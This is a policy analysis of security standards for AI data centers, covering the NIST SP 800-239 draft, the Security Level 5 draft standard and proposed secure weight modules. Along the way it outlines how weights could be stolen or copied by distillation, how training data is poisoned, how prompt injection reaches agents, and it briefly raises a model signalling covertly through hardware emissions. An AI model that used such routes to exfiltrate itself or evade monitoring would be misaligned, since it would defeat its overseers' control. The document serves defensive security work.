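A frontier model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet its weights can fit on a few pocket-sized drives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, describes three ways weights could leave a data center over a network: the main network, the management network and covert channels. But the report also says weights are easier to defend than a research idea, because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or read them out over the telephone.

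Classified facilities already handle physical security well. SCIF rules restrict personal electronic devices, and SP 800-53 has a family of controls on drives and other storage media.

RAND found no common standard that defines model weights or checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, as critical data. A checkpoint lets a team resume an interrupted run, but it is also a portable copy of the model. General backup rules can also conflict with RAND's advice to keep few copies. The supercomputing overlay's integrity control covers system software and firmware but leaves out user-managed data, which would normally include a model's weights.

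An agency could close much of this gap without waiting for a new standard. CNSS lets agencies define types of information that NIST's lists leave out, and the owner of the information sets its ratings. An agency could therefore define model weights as a type and rate them high for confidentiality and integrity. A common standard would mainly ensure that every agency did this in the same way.

### Poisoned training data

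Poisoning, which means using training data to plant hidden behavior in a model, is the clearest example of a threat that existing rules fail to cover, even though several of them look relevant.

Hashing, a common safeguard, computes a short fingerprint of a file so that staff can detect later changes, but the fingerprint will still match if an adversary wrote the original document. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they can miss a poisoned report that contains only ordinary sentences. Input validation can check that data has the right form, which a well-made forgery will have.

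SP 800-223 warns that attackers can exploit the supply chain of the data fed to a supercomputer, but the overlay contains no test for poisoned content. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the field lacks a common vocabulary for reporting such incidents.

A new control would not be enough while poisoning cannot be reliably detected. A standard could instead require records of where each piece of data came from, limits on who can add to a training set, and tests of the model after every round of training. Those measures would catch some attacks and help investigators trace others. An agency that only runs a finished model avoids the risk of poisoning through its own training data, but still has to trust the developer's data.

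### Buildings and power beyond the scale of a SCIF

An agency could in principle accredit a very large building under ICD 705's construction rules, but the rules are easiest to follow in an office or a vault. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants as few openings in the perimeter as possible and says that electrical utilities should enter at a single point. Any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (just under 10 by 10 inches) generally needs bars or a grille.

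A data center drawing 100 megawatts must remove 100 megawatts of heat, which takes very large ducts or extensive piping. Designers also prefer to bring in power by more than one route so that a single fault does not shut the data center down. Each metal pipe or cable through a shielded wall may need TEMPEST treatment. Under the specification, US citizens are the preferred builders, and workers who are not citizens require extra precautions. This is manageable for a suite of offices but much harder for a construction site with thousands of people.

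These problems come from the scale of AI data centers rather than from missing rules. One solution is to draw the secure perimeter tightly around the machines that hold weights and secret data, leaving the generators and cooling plant in a guarded area outside it. The accrediting official can also approve alternative construction methods case by case, but this is slow, and different agencies might approve different methods. The Security Level 5 draft adapts ICD 705 to data centers to address these problems.

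ICD 705 is chiefly about secrecy rather than keeping the power on. SP 800-53 includes emergency power, but the 2025 draft overlay lets supercomputer operators decide whether the computing zone needs it, on the grounds that backup power is expensive and an interrupted job can be restarted. That reasoning suits a training run, which can usually resume from its last checkpoint, better than it does a model in military use.

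## The NIST draft on AI data center security

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) addresses many of these gaps. NIST released it on 27 July 2026 as the initial public draft of SP 800-239 and accepted comments until 25 September. Yang Guo is the first author of both NIST documents on supercomputer security, and Bennett Tomlinson works at CAISI.

The introduction cites the AI Action Plan's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson add that such data centers are designed to train models as well as run them, although the plan's passage mentions only deployment. They present the draft as a threat and gap analysis with basic recommendations, not as the standard itself, and say it should "lay the groundwork" for later security guidelines.

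In March, NIST (2026) had briefed its advisory committee on a longer sequence of work: an industry workshop, a gap analysis, a baseline standard with add-ons for higher security, and an overlay based on existing NIST documents. The gap analysis was meant to find where existing data center standards fall short for AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation had already tried to do. SP 800-239 corresponds to that step, but Guo and Tomlinson instead compare AI data centers with supercomputers.

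### A training job and a user request

The draft keeps the four zones of NIST's supercomputer model (access, management, computing and data storage) but changes what happens in them.

Suppose an agency wants to train a model on a large collection of documents and images. The files enter through a data transfer node in the access zone, which moves them at high speed and logs the traffic. They go into the data storage zone in their original formats. Machines in the computing zone then convert them into tokens, the small units of data that a model processes, and scheduling software in the management zone assigns the training job to a group of accelerators.

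Each accelerator keeps weights and training data in high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the chip. For each batch of data, the accelerators compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight, and exchange them to stay synchronized. Fast links carry this traffic within a rack, and a separate network carries it between racks. The job regularly saves a checkpoint to the storage zone. When training ends, a person approves the model before users can access it.

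A user's request instead enters through the AI gateway, a control point in the access zone that can screen the prompt for malicious instructions, track how much computing the user consumes and reject excessive requests. The gateway sends the prompt to a server in the computing zone that has the model loaded. In a system with retrieval-augmented generation, software also searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The accelerators then produce the answer one token at a time, caching intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each token. The answer returns through the gateway, which can filter it for sensitive information.

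In an intelligence agency, this approach would leave secret data in several places, including the search database, the cache and the logs. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log every query together with the model's response. These logs would help catch misuse, but they would soon become a valuable intelligence collection in their own right. The draft doesn't specify how long operators should keep them or who may read them.

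### How an AI data center differs from a supercomputer

| Feature | Supercomputer | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Scientific simulation | Training models and answering requests |
| Number format | 32 or 64 bits | 16 bits, increasingly 8 |
| Main storage | Parallel file systems | Object storage, with file systems and databases for particular jobs |
| Job management | Often Slurm, a scheduler for large computing jobs | Slurm or, increasingly, Kubernetes, which runs software in isolated containers |
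| Contact with the outside | User logins and file transfers | The same, plus an AI gateway and more exchange of data and models |

Guo and Tomlinson discuss the shorter number formats as a way to save time, memory and power, but these formats also reduce the amount of data a thief has to move. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and one terabyte at 8 bits.

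The newest AI data centers are also far larger than the largest traditional supercomputers, and their hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. A single failed machine can stop a training run that has been going for weeks. The amount of activity makes it hard to spot an intruder in real time, and staff who see machines crash every day may not suspect sabotage when another one does.

The access zone changes the most. A supercomputer serves a fairly stable group of researchers, whereas a commercial AI service takes requests from the public and pulls in data from many outside systems. A classified site would fall between the two, because its users would be cleared and its networks closed, but it would still steadily take in untrusted material.

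### Threats from shared hardware

The draft lists 14 groups of threats and challenges. Several come from multi-tenancy, in which customers who don't trust each other use the same equipment. Operators may divide a single accelerator among customers to use more of its capacity. If the system doesn't clear the chip's memory after one job, the next customer may be able to read the data left there. On an intelligence agency's cluster, that could expose one compartment's reports to an analyst cleared only for another.

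A tenant could also damage someone else's model. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so many times that it disturbs the charge in neighboring rows and flips bits there. Guo and Tomlinson cite GPUHammer, a 2025 study by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, as evidence that the method works on graphics processors and can severely reduce a model's accuracy. The draft doesn't assess how easy the attack would be in a working data center.

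Sharing also creates what the draft calls a three-way "trust dilemma". The users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the facility from the software the other two bring. A government site could face the same problem if an agency ran an AI company's model on a cloud provider's machines. The agency can vet both companies, but they would still have secrets to keep from each other.

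### Firmware, the supply chain and insiders

Each server has a baseboard management controller, which can restart the server remotely, change its startup settings and install firmware. An attacker who takes over this controller could plant code in the motherboard's flash memory, where it runs before the operating system starts and remains if the disk is replaced. A customer who rents a whole physical server might also be able to plant such code and leave it for the next customer.

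Guo and Tomlinson use PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building AI models, as an example of software supply chain risk. In December 2022 an attacker slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into the software that PyTorch's test version depended on. An air gap would have made it harder for the code to send stolen data out, but staff could still have carried the code in with other updates. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. These cases show that attackers with far fewer resources than a state can compromise the software supply chain.

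The section on insiders is weaker. It warns that employees, contractors and administrators could steal or sabotage models, but gives no examples. It also counts AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously. This is useful, since an agent that maintains a cluster might have an administrator's permissions and follow a malicious instruction hidden in a file. However, the draft has no separate rules for what such an agent may do.

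### Chips that give wrong answers

Silent data corruption is a fault rather than an attack. A defective chip occasionally gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error, and the mistake spreads into the training run or the model's answer. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. They cite Google, which screens its hardware, adds software checks and builds in redundancy. An operator can, for instance, run the same calculation on two chips and compare the results, but doing this for everything would double the computing needed.

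This threat matters at a military site because a wrong answer could influence a decision. It also complicates any investigation, because a hardware fault, poisoned training data or deliberate tampering could each make a model behave oddly. The draft doesn't offer a way to tell these causes apart.

### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model by distillation, an attacker sends it a very large number of prompts, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The copy is usually smaller and cheaper to run. It may perform well on the subjects the prompts covered and much worse on others, so the attacker gets less than by stealing the weights. Guo and Tomlinson refer to cases Anthropic has flagged in which attackers used large-scale automated queries.

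Distillation is hard to stop because each prompt can look ordinary. Only the volume or pattern of prompts may reveal the attack, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts. The draft proposes logging queries and having another AI system assess prompts before they reach the model. Limiting each user's requests also helps, since distillation needs so many of them.

Distillation matters less for a classified data center than the draft's emphasis suggests. A foreign state would find it much easier to query the model developer's public service than to get an account on a Top Secret network. The main exception is a model that the agency has fine-tuned on its own secrets, because that version isn't available anywhere else. NIST also listed guidelines for developers on preventing distillation among its upcoming publications in March, and those guidelines are a better place for most of this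 advice.

Attackers can also feed a model text that overrides its instructions, which is called prompt injection. This text might be in a hostile document in an intelligence collection. Someone with an account could slow the service for everyone else by sending requests that need an unusually large amount of computing.

### Training across several sites

Companies sometimes connect data centers because one site can't supply enough space, power or cooling for a training run. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft's link between sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which uses dedicated fiber-optic cables. They warn that an attacker could intercept the traffic or secretly insert themselves between the two ends.

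The NIST draft says that connecting data centers requires exposing internal networks to public infrastructure. This is too broad, since its example relies on dedicated cables. But even a dedicated cable runs for hundreds of miles outside any guarded perimeter, where a state could tap it. Encrypting the link is the obvious defense, yet the chapter on solutions has no measure specifically for traffic between sites.

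### The proposed defenses

Zero trust means designing a network on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside it. Every user, device and program, wherever it is, has to continuously prove its identity and its right to use each resource. A stolen administrator password should therefore not give an intruder access to the whole cluster.

Guo and Tomlinson go further and write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This claim is too strong because the machines that run a model must have access to its weights, so an attacker who controls one of them may already have part or all of the model. The draft also doesn't explain how to apply continuous checks to the direct memory traffic between accelerators, where the existing rules already work poorly.

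The draft proposes defending against firmware attacks with a hardware root of trust, a component built so that nobody can alter its basic functions. When a server starts, this component checks the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware then checks the next piece of software, and so on up to the operating system. The server can refuse to start if code planted through a management controller lacks a valid signature, but flaws in firmware signed by the manufacturer would still get through.

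Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Operators can encrypt data on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt it to use it, and someone who controls the operating system can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that other software on the machine can't read. The chip typically also produces a signed record of the software running there, which the model's owner checks before releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

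This could ease the trust dilemma considerably. A cloud provider could run a company's model on an agency's documents without its administrators seeing either. But all three would still have to trust the chip maker, and a state with $1 billion to spend could look for flaws in the chip or try to extract its keys. Confidential computing also conflicts with the draft's recommendation to monitor prompts for attacks, because an operator that can't see the prompts can't monitor them unless the monitoring software also runs inside the protected area. Guo and Tomlinson recommend both measures without discussing the conflict.

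The NIST draft describes the AI gateway as a "critical security chokepoint". One possible flaw is broken object-level authorization, where a service checks that a user has logged in but not that the user may see the requested record. In an intelligence agency, a model with this flaw could summarize a report for someone who isn't allowed to open it. A filter for dangerous prompts wouldn't help, since the question itself could be innocent. The system has to check the user's access to every document it retrieves.

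The draft would also require a person to approve some actions, such as putting a new model into use. The approver would confirm that the model is the right version and that the people involved had permission. This would prevent many accidents and hinder a lone insider. But it offers little protection against a poisoned model, which can pass through every step of the process with correct documentation. The draft also doesn't require a second approver, so an insider with approval rights could approve their own change.

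Guo and Tomlinson recommend handling hardware failures by saving checkpoints and recomputing only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. They also want operators to build security and continuous compliance checks into a data center from the start. This is good engineering advice, but the draft gives designers no test for whether a data center is secure enough.

### No level of attacker

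Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers as a threat to the access zone and nation-states as a threat to the hardware supply chain. But they don't specify what level of attacker a facility must withstand to meet the AI Action Plan's demand, and they don't use RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues aim for the highest level on that scale.

Without a target, it is hard to judge whether the measures are sufficient. For example, the draft calls for an access zone "properly configured and equipped with sufficient resources", but an inspector could not verify this without knowing what the zone is supposed to resist. The only measure the draft associates specifically with high-security sites is a limit on the rate at which data enters and leaves, and it suggests no figure for that limit. It mentions air gaps only to say that operators sometimes need them to protect training data and comply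 with the law.

The draft's examples also suggest a mainly civilian readership. Its discussion of sensitive data covers European and Californian privacy law, medical records and controlled unclassified information (government data that is restricted but not secret), but not classified data. Companies may use the draft voluntarily. Like NIST's other guidelines, it doesn't apply by default to national security systems, which are the systems the AI Action Plan's passage was about.

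The work can still help defense and intelligence agencies, because they use the same chips, firmware and software libraries as everyone else. A shared description of the weaknesses is a reasonable place to begin. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had recommended developing a standard in phases, starting with current best practices and later adding protection against sophisticated states. NIST's March plan for a baseline with higher-security add-ons takes much the same approach. The add-ons would be the natural place to specify which attackers to defend against, but SP 800-239 doesn't include any add-ons.

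### The unnamed companion project

The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the equipment that controls power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to what Guo and Tomlinson call a "correlative initiative". They don't name it, identify who runs it or give a date. The draft describes supply chain and insider threats at length, but many of the measures against them are out of scope.

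These omissions matter for a high-security facility. An attacker can, for example, stop the computing by shutting down the cooling system, without breaking into any server.

A virtual workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026 provides the best clue to the initiative. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the two NIST groups behind the draft organized the workshop with the Defense Department's supercomputing program as part of NIST's effort to develop secure AI data center standards. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists Tomlinson's talk, "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", directly before Guo's talk on the computing environment. Tomlinson also chaired the session on construction, physical security and the control of power and cooling. The initiative is therefore probably a wider framework led by CAISI that includes SP 800-239, but NIST has not confirmed this.

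The workshop does show that defense and intelligence officials have some involvement. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, and staff from the Defense Department's program helped run the discussions. Speakers from RAND and the SL5 project presented their own standards, including RAND's for Security Level 3. NIST could adopt parts of these for its higher levels instead of writing everything itself.

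The companion initiative had no known publications as of early December 2026. NIST is revising SP 800-82, its general guide to securing industrial control equipment, and planned to release a draft later in the year. The guide would be relevant to power and cooling systems, but nothing connects the revision to the AI data center project.

### Comments and revisions

The workshop was supposed to gather the views of industry and researchers, but it ended on a Thursday and the draft came out the following Monday, so its discussions can hardly have influenced this version. Written comments were therefore the main way for outsiders to change the draft. Neither a published collection of those comments nor a revised draft had surfaced by early December. Anyone can request the comments under the Freedom of Information Act.

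The law firm Wiley Rein published an early reaction to the draft for its clients, though not as a formal comment, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The firm wrote that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but places more of the obligations on data center operators than on users or model owners. It encouraged companies to ask NIST for flexibility, partly because the final text could later appear in government contracts.

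Wiley Rein advises companies that would have to meet such requirements, so its preference for flexibility is unsurprising. Its point about operators is still fair, because an operator can't tell whether a developer trained a model on poisoned data and may not know which of an agency's analysts should see which reports. But more flexibility would make the draft even less useful as a standard for high-security sites, where an inspector needs to know exactly who must do what.

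## The Security Level 5 draft standard

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), version 0.1 of March 2026, is the most demanding public specification for an AI data center. Unlike the NIST draft, it names the kind of attack a facility has to withstand, which is RAND's top category of state operation. Thiergart and colleagues started from that threat and worked out what a building, its machines and its staff would need to defeat it. They wrote the standard mainly for AI companies, so an agency would have to adapt parts of it.

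### Nevo's proposal to the government

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), an essay by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that companies would not build such a facility without help. It said that no existing site could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo is also the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights.

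Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, they bear only part of the harm when security fails. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door for use in a war, the company loses nothing in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. The essay therefore assigns much of the work to the government.

| Agency | Task |
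|---|---|
| National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy | Coordinate the agencies over two to three years |
| CAISI, Defense and Energy | Study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including by converting existing sites |
| Defense or Energy | Run small pilot facilities, then lead full-scale construction |
| NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a test, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception |
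| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Develop screening for AI staff with sensitive access |
| National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency | Fund AI hardware that resists physical attack |
| Commerce Department | Map the supply chain for AI hardware and software |

The pilots would run models but not pretrain them. They would test individual security measures, serve government clients, and offer emergency protection for a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

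Nevo wanted the country to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately, and argued that this would not in itself slow AI development. The argument is convincing for research, screening and feasibility studies, but less so for a full-scale facility, which would need chips that could be used elsewhere.

### The authors and their intended reader

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, shares this idea of an option. It began in March 2025 and belongs to a nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It had about 40 members at the time of Thiergart's talk *Security*, and according to the draft, its technical side alone has 100 people. They come from frontier AI companies, government security, and data center operators.

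The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others. It states that contributors do not necessarily endorse the document. The list of contributors, which the draft describes as unfinished, does not identify anyone as a current government official.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its main example is a company whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. The Task Force argues that a model at that point creates more value by doing research inside the company than by serving customers, so the network it describes has no public users. An agency with thousands of analysts would still have many users to serve, although they also work on closed networks.

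The draft is an overlay on NIST's control catalog, SP 800-53. Each entry reproduces one control, then adds guidance or fills in a value that NIST left open. A separate chapter adapts ICD 705, the directive on secure rooms, because the catalog has no equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues count 43 controls in the web edition, which they updated on 4 June 2026 without changing the version number. Ten of those controls mostly refer the reader to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk.

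Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. The complete standard is meant to build on IL6, the Defense Department's requirements for Secret data in the cloud. Until it is written, nobody can build or inspect a whole facility from the SL5 draft alone.

### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 Network is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. It contains researchers' tools and less sensitive models, and researchers work on it. It can span several sites, including offices far from the data center, if every site follows the same physical security rules.

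This network contains the weight enclaves. An enclave holds the models the company has chosen for the highest protection and every system that handles their weights directly, whether for training, fine-tuning, inference or research on a model's inner workings. Someone at a workstation on the SL5 Network sends a request into the enclave through a controlled interface. The accelerators there compute the answer, which returns through the same interface while the weights stay in the enclave.

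Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Staff must carry large files between them on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

Enclaves block software by default. Developers have to test each program and sign it cryptographically before it can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively next to the weights. These rules prevent an intruder from just starting a program that copies the weights, but they also slow down fault diagnosis. Researchers can work more freely on the rest of the SL5 Network, where model-written experiments run in confined environments with few privileges.

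Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different makers. If a foreign intelligence service knows of a flaw in one, the other still protects the data. The NSA applies the same "Rule of Two" to commercial equipment on classified networks. The draft standard also requires both devices to meet at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption equipment.

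Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area also need a protective conduit or an alarm, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, from the June edition, still asks whether any long-distance link can be safe from a top state attacker, even with several encryptors. If none can, the draft's fallback is to carry large transfers by hand. Government agencies and their contractors are better placed because they can get encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard.

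Using two devices in a row also makes the link less reliable, because the failure of either one can cut it. The Task Force has yet to work out how to provide backups for encryptors that block all traffic when they fail.

### The cap on outgoing data

The draft's most distinctive defense is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Like the cap RAND recommends, it relies on the large size of model weights. According to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, a low enough limit might keep the weights in even if an attacker took full control of the machines that run the model. Such limits are also relatively simple to enforce.

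The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the speed of the connection. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which a thief could copy in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second.

The same limit determines how many people can use the model. For the table, suppose an average answer is 500 words, or about 3,000 bytes of plain text, and each user gets 20 answers in an eight-hour day. Suppose also that requests arrive evenly and only the answers leave the enclave.

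| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Answers in eight hours | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 120 billion | No practical limit |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 12 million | 600,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 1.2 million | 60,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 120,000 | 6,000 |

The slowest of these connections is roughly as fast as two dial-up modems. Even so, it could serve an agency of about 2,000 people without delays, assuming the busiest hour brings three times the average traffic.

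AI agents would use up the allowance much faster. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, produces 3,200 bits per second. If all of that output had to leave the enclave, 100 kilobits per second would be enough for only 31 agents running continuously. Sending a one-megabyte image would take 80 seconds.

The draft standard suggests several ways to reduce the amount of data crossing the enclave's boundary. Operators can send only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into one. They can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave. They can also have the protected model write only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

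The cap would suit an intelligence agency in some ways because it applies only to outgoing data. The agency could send in large quantities of images and intercepts and take out short written reports, although the cap would not protect the reports themselves.

The draft gives no figure for the limit. The June text of this control, in the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, tells organizations to set it by the size of their models and the attackers they expect. The right number does depend on the model, but the draft could have specified a minimum time for a theft and let each operator calculate the speed. Without that minimum, two facilities could both claim to follow the control even if stealing the weights would take days at one and years at the other.

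A period of 2.5 years also gives limited reassurance, since RAND's top attacker can work on one target for years. A thief could halve both the file size and the time by rounding the weights to 4 bits, which makes the model slightly worse. But copying at that speed would take up the whole connection, and users would notice that they had stopped getting answers. With a tenth of the capacity, the full file would take 25 years. The draft also calls for monitoring outgoing traffic, including for data hidden in ordinary answers.

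The cap can't prevent distillation, because the attacker collects answers instead of weights. In January 2026, the Hacker News user jesse__ objected that attackers always have indirect access to a model through its answers. Another user, luiscosio, apparently the draft's co-author Luis Cosio, replied that the group was prototyping air-gapped or very low-bandwidth gateways for inference. Those would help only if they were very slow. At 100 kilobits per second, nearly 400 gigabytes of text could leave in a year, which is plenty for training an imitation.

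### Rooms and racks

The draft uses the SCIF terms Red Zone and Black Zone. People and machines may handle protected information only in a Red Zone, which must be fully enclosed and built to ICD 705's standards. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. Everyone enters a Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, as are windows unless a safety code requires them.

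Both the room and each rack of machines that processes a protected model need shielding. The rack's shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Shielding guards against ordinary spying, but Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an advanced model might learn to communicate secretly with someone outside by varying the signals its own hardware gives off.

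The draft leaves several expensive decisions open, including how much shielding a rack needs and whether an enclave requires its own rack, room or building. It also lets a company apply only some of ICD 705's rules, depending on whether the company is worried only about stolen weights or also about sabotage and stolen research. The draft suggests that the directive itself may need an update for AI data centers.

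A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building. The Security Level 5 draft standard questions whether such self-certification means much, and there is good reason to doubt it, since the company also pays for any delay. A government facility would avoid this problem because an accrediting official from the agency would make the decision.

### Staff

The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary staff to SenL-5 for those entrusted with the weights.

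| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval |
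| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

The background form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for government security clearances. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

No one may work alone with the weights. Two people must approve each sensitive operation, and at least one must hold SenL-5. Software can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times.

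The escort rule looks unworkable in a large company. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, yet every workstation on the SL5 Network has to be in one. A researcher with SenL-4 would need a SenL-5 colleague alongside all day. To avoid this, the company would have to give its highest level to nearly everyone who used the network, which would defeat the purpose of having five levels. An agency could handle this more easily, since SCIFs already depend on everyone inside having the right clearance.

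The Security Level 5 draft standard concedes that private vetting may not be good enough. According to *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), government investigators can examine a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and may use a polygraph. Lying to them can be a crime. Commercial checks usually cover little more than criminal records and past jobs.

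The agenda gives two examples of the threat. In the first, North Korean operatives used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get technology jobs in the United States. In the second, a US court convicted a former Google engineer who had taken thousands of pages of confidential AI material to help China. Better checks might well have caught the false identities, but it is less clear that they would have stopped the engineer, whose identity was real.

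Because vetting has limits, the draft includes the two-person rule. It also suggests that companies seek government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. It doesn't settle how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or whether privacy law in states such as California and Illinois allows the monitoring. A government site with cleared staff avoids most of these problems, though some government staff with clearances have been spies.

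### Requirements for the chips

A host, the ordinary computer in the same server, normally controls the accelerator. Someone who takes over the host can often read the accelerator's memory. The draft therefore requires an accelerator that can protect its data from the host.

The accelerator starts up with firmware signed by the manufacturer, then uses a secret key from the factory to prove its identity and what software it is running. The sender checks this proof and sends the data encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the data and computes the result. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access.

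Accelerators also have to verify each other's identity and encrypt everything they exchange. This is much stricter than NIST's supercomputing overlay, which accepts that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet. The draft doesn't estimate how much the encryption would slow a model down.

Signed code isn't sufficient either, because an intruder on the host might combine approved operations that are harmless alone into a sequence that leaks the weights. One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that no combination of those can leak anything. The Task Force doesn't yet know whether either remedy will work for all the jobs an enclave has to run.

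Current chips fall short of what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, so the accelerator doesn't control it. More seriously, commercial makers don't design their chips to resist physical attacks, and SL5 has to stop attackers such as a bribed technician with access to the machine room.

The Security Level 5 draft standard calls for chips that detect tampering and, if necessary, erase their secrets. Buyers have to request these features while the maker is still designing the chip, because nobody can add them to finished silicon. Buyers should then test a sample of each delivery to confirm that the protections work. But the draft cannot make chip companies agree, and it lists whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time as an open question. Until such chips are available, walls, guards and the two-person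 rule have to compensate for the missing protections.

### Screening incoming data

All data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the SL5 Network. Automated detectors scan text, images, audio, video and code for poisoned training data, attempts to override a model's rules, and other hostile content. Data that passes may enter the network, and people review what the detectors flag.

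The draft is inconsistent about human review. In the overview, data stays in staging until both the detectors and human reviewers have finished. The detailed control requires people to review only flagged data, and allows them to check just a sample of it. Only the looser requirement is practical for a large training set, but it lets anything the detectors miss leave staging without human review.

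Because reliable detection is still unsolved, the draft requires companies to invest in research on better detectors. Operators must also record which version of a detector examined each piece of data, so that they can scan it again when detection improves. Rescanning is worthwhile for stored documents, but it can't undo their effect on a model that has already trained on them.

This control is poorly suited to intelligence work. Data that fails the screening must stay out, but an analyst may want to study a foreign document that contains an attack on AI systems. An agency would need either a separate, disposable model for such material or an exception to the rule.

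### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution to the weakness of commercial chips. Their "secure weight module" would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant device. It would accept requests and return answers, but would have no command for reading the weights. Organizations already keep encryption keys in much simpler devices of this kind, called hardware security modules.

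Confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. Because it would be much simpler, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections hold.

Part of the device's memory would accept the model weights once and never allow changes. Another part would hold the requests, intermediate results and answers, with fixed connections designed to keep the weights from leaking into it. A separate monitor would watch for any operation outside the permitted set. If someone tried to open the case, the device would detect it and erase its contents.

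An attacker could still learn about the model from its answers. For each token, a model computes a probability for every possible choice, and the full list of probabilities would help an attacker reconstruct the model. The module could release only the most likely choices, hide the model's reasoning or add a little random noise, but distillation, which trains another model on the answers, would still be possible. Cryptographers spent decades establishing how a device can use a key without revealing it, and Gekker and colleagues say no comparable body of work exists for AI models.

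The design also raises practical questions for an agency. The agenda describes a module containing roughly one full graphics processor, but a frontier model usually needs many, so the modules would have to exchange data over links that also need protection. Memory that accepts weights only once makes it harder to replace an outdated model. Someone must also hold the keys that control which weights a module accepts. In today's confidential computing, the chip maker usually holds them, which an intelligence agency might not want. The module would only run models, so training would need different hardware.

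*AI Security Priorities* cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years, and puts the complete module several years away. The experts behind the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance but not in their top ten for cost-effectiveness. That seems fair, since the device would be very valuable if it worked but nobody has built one.

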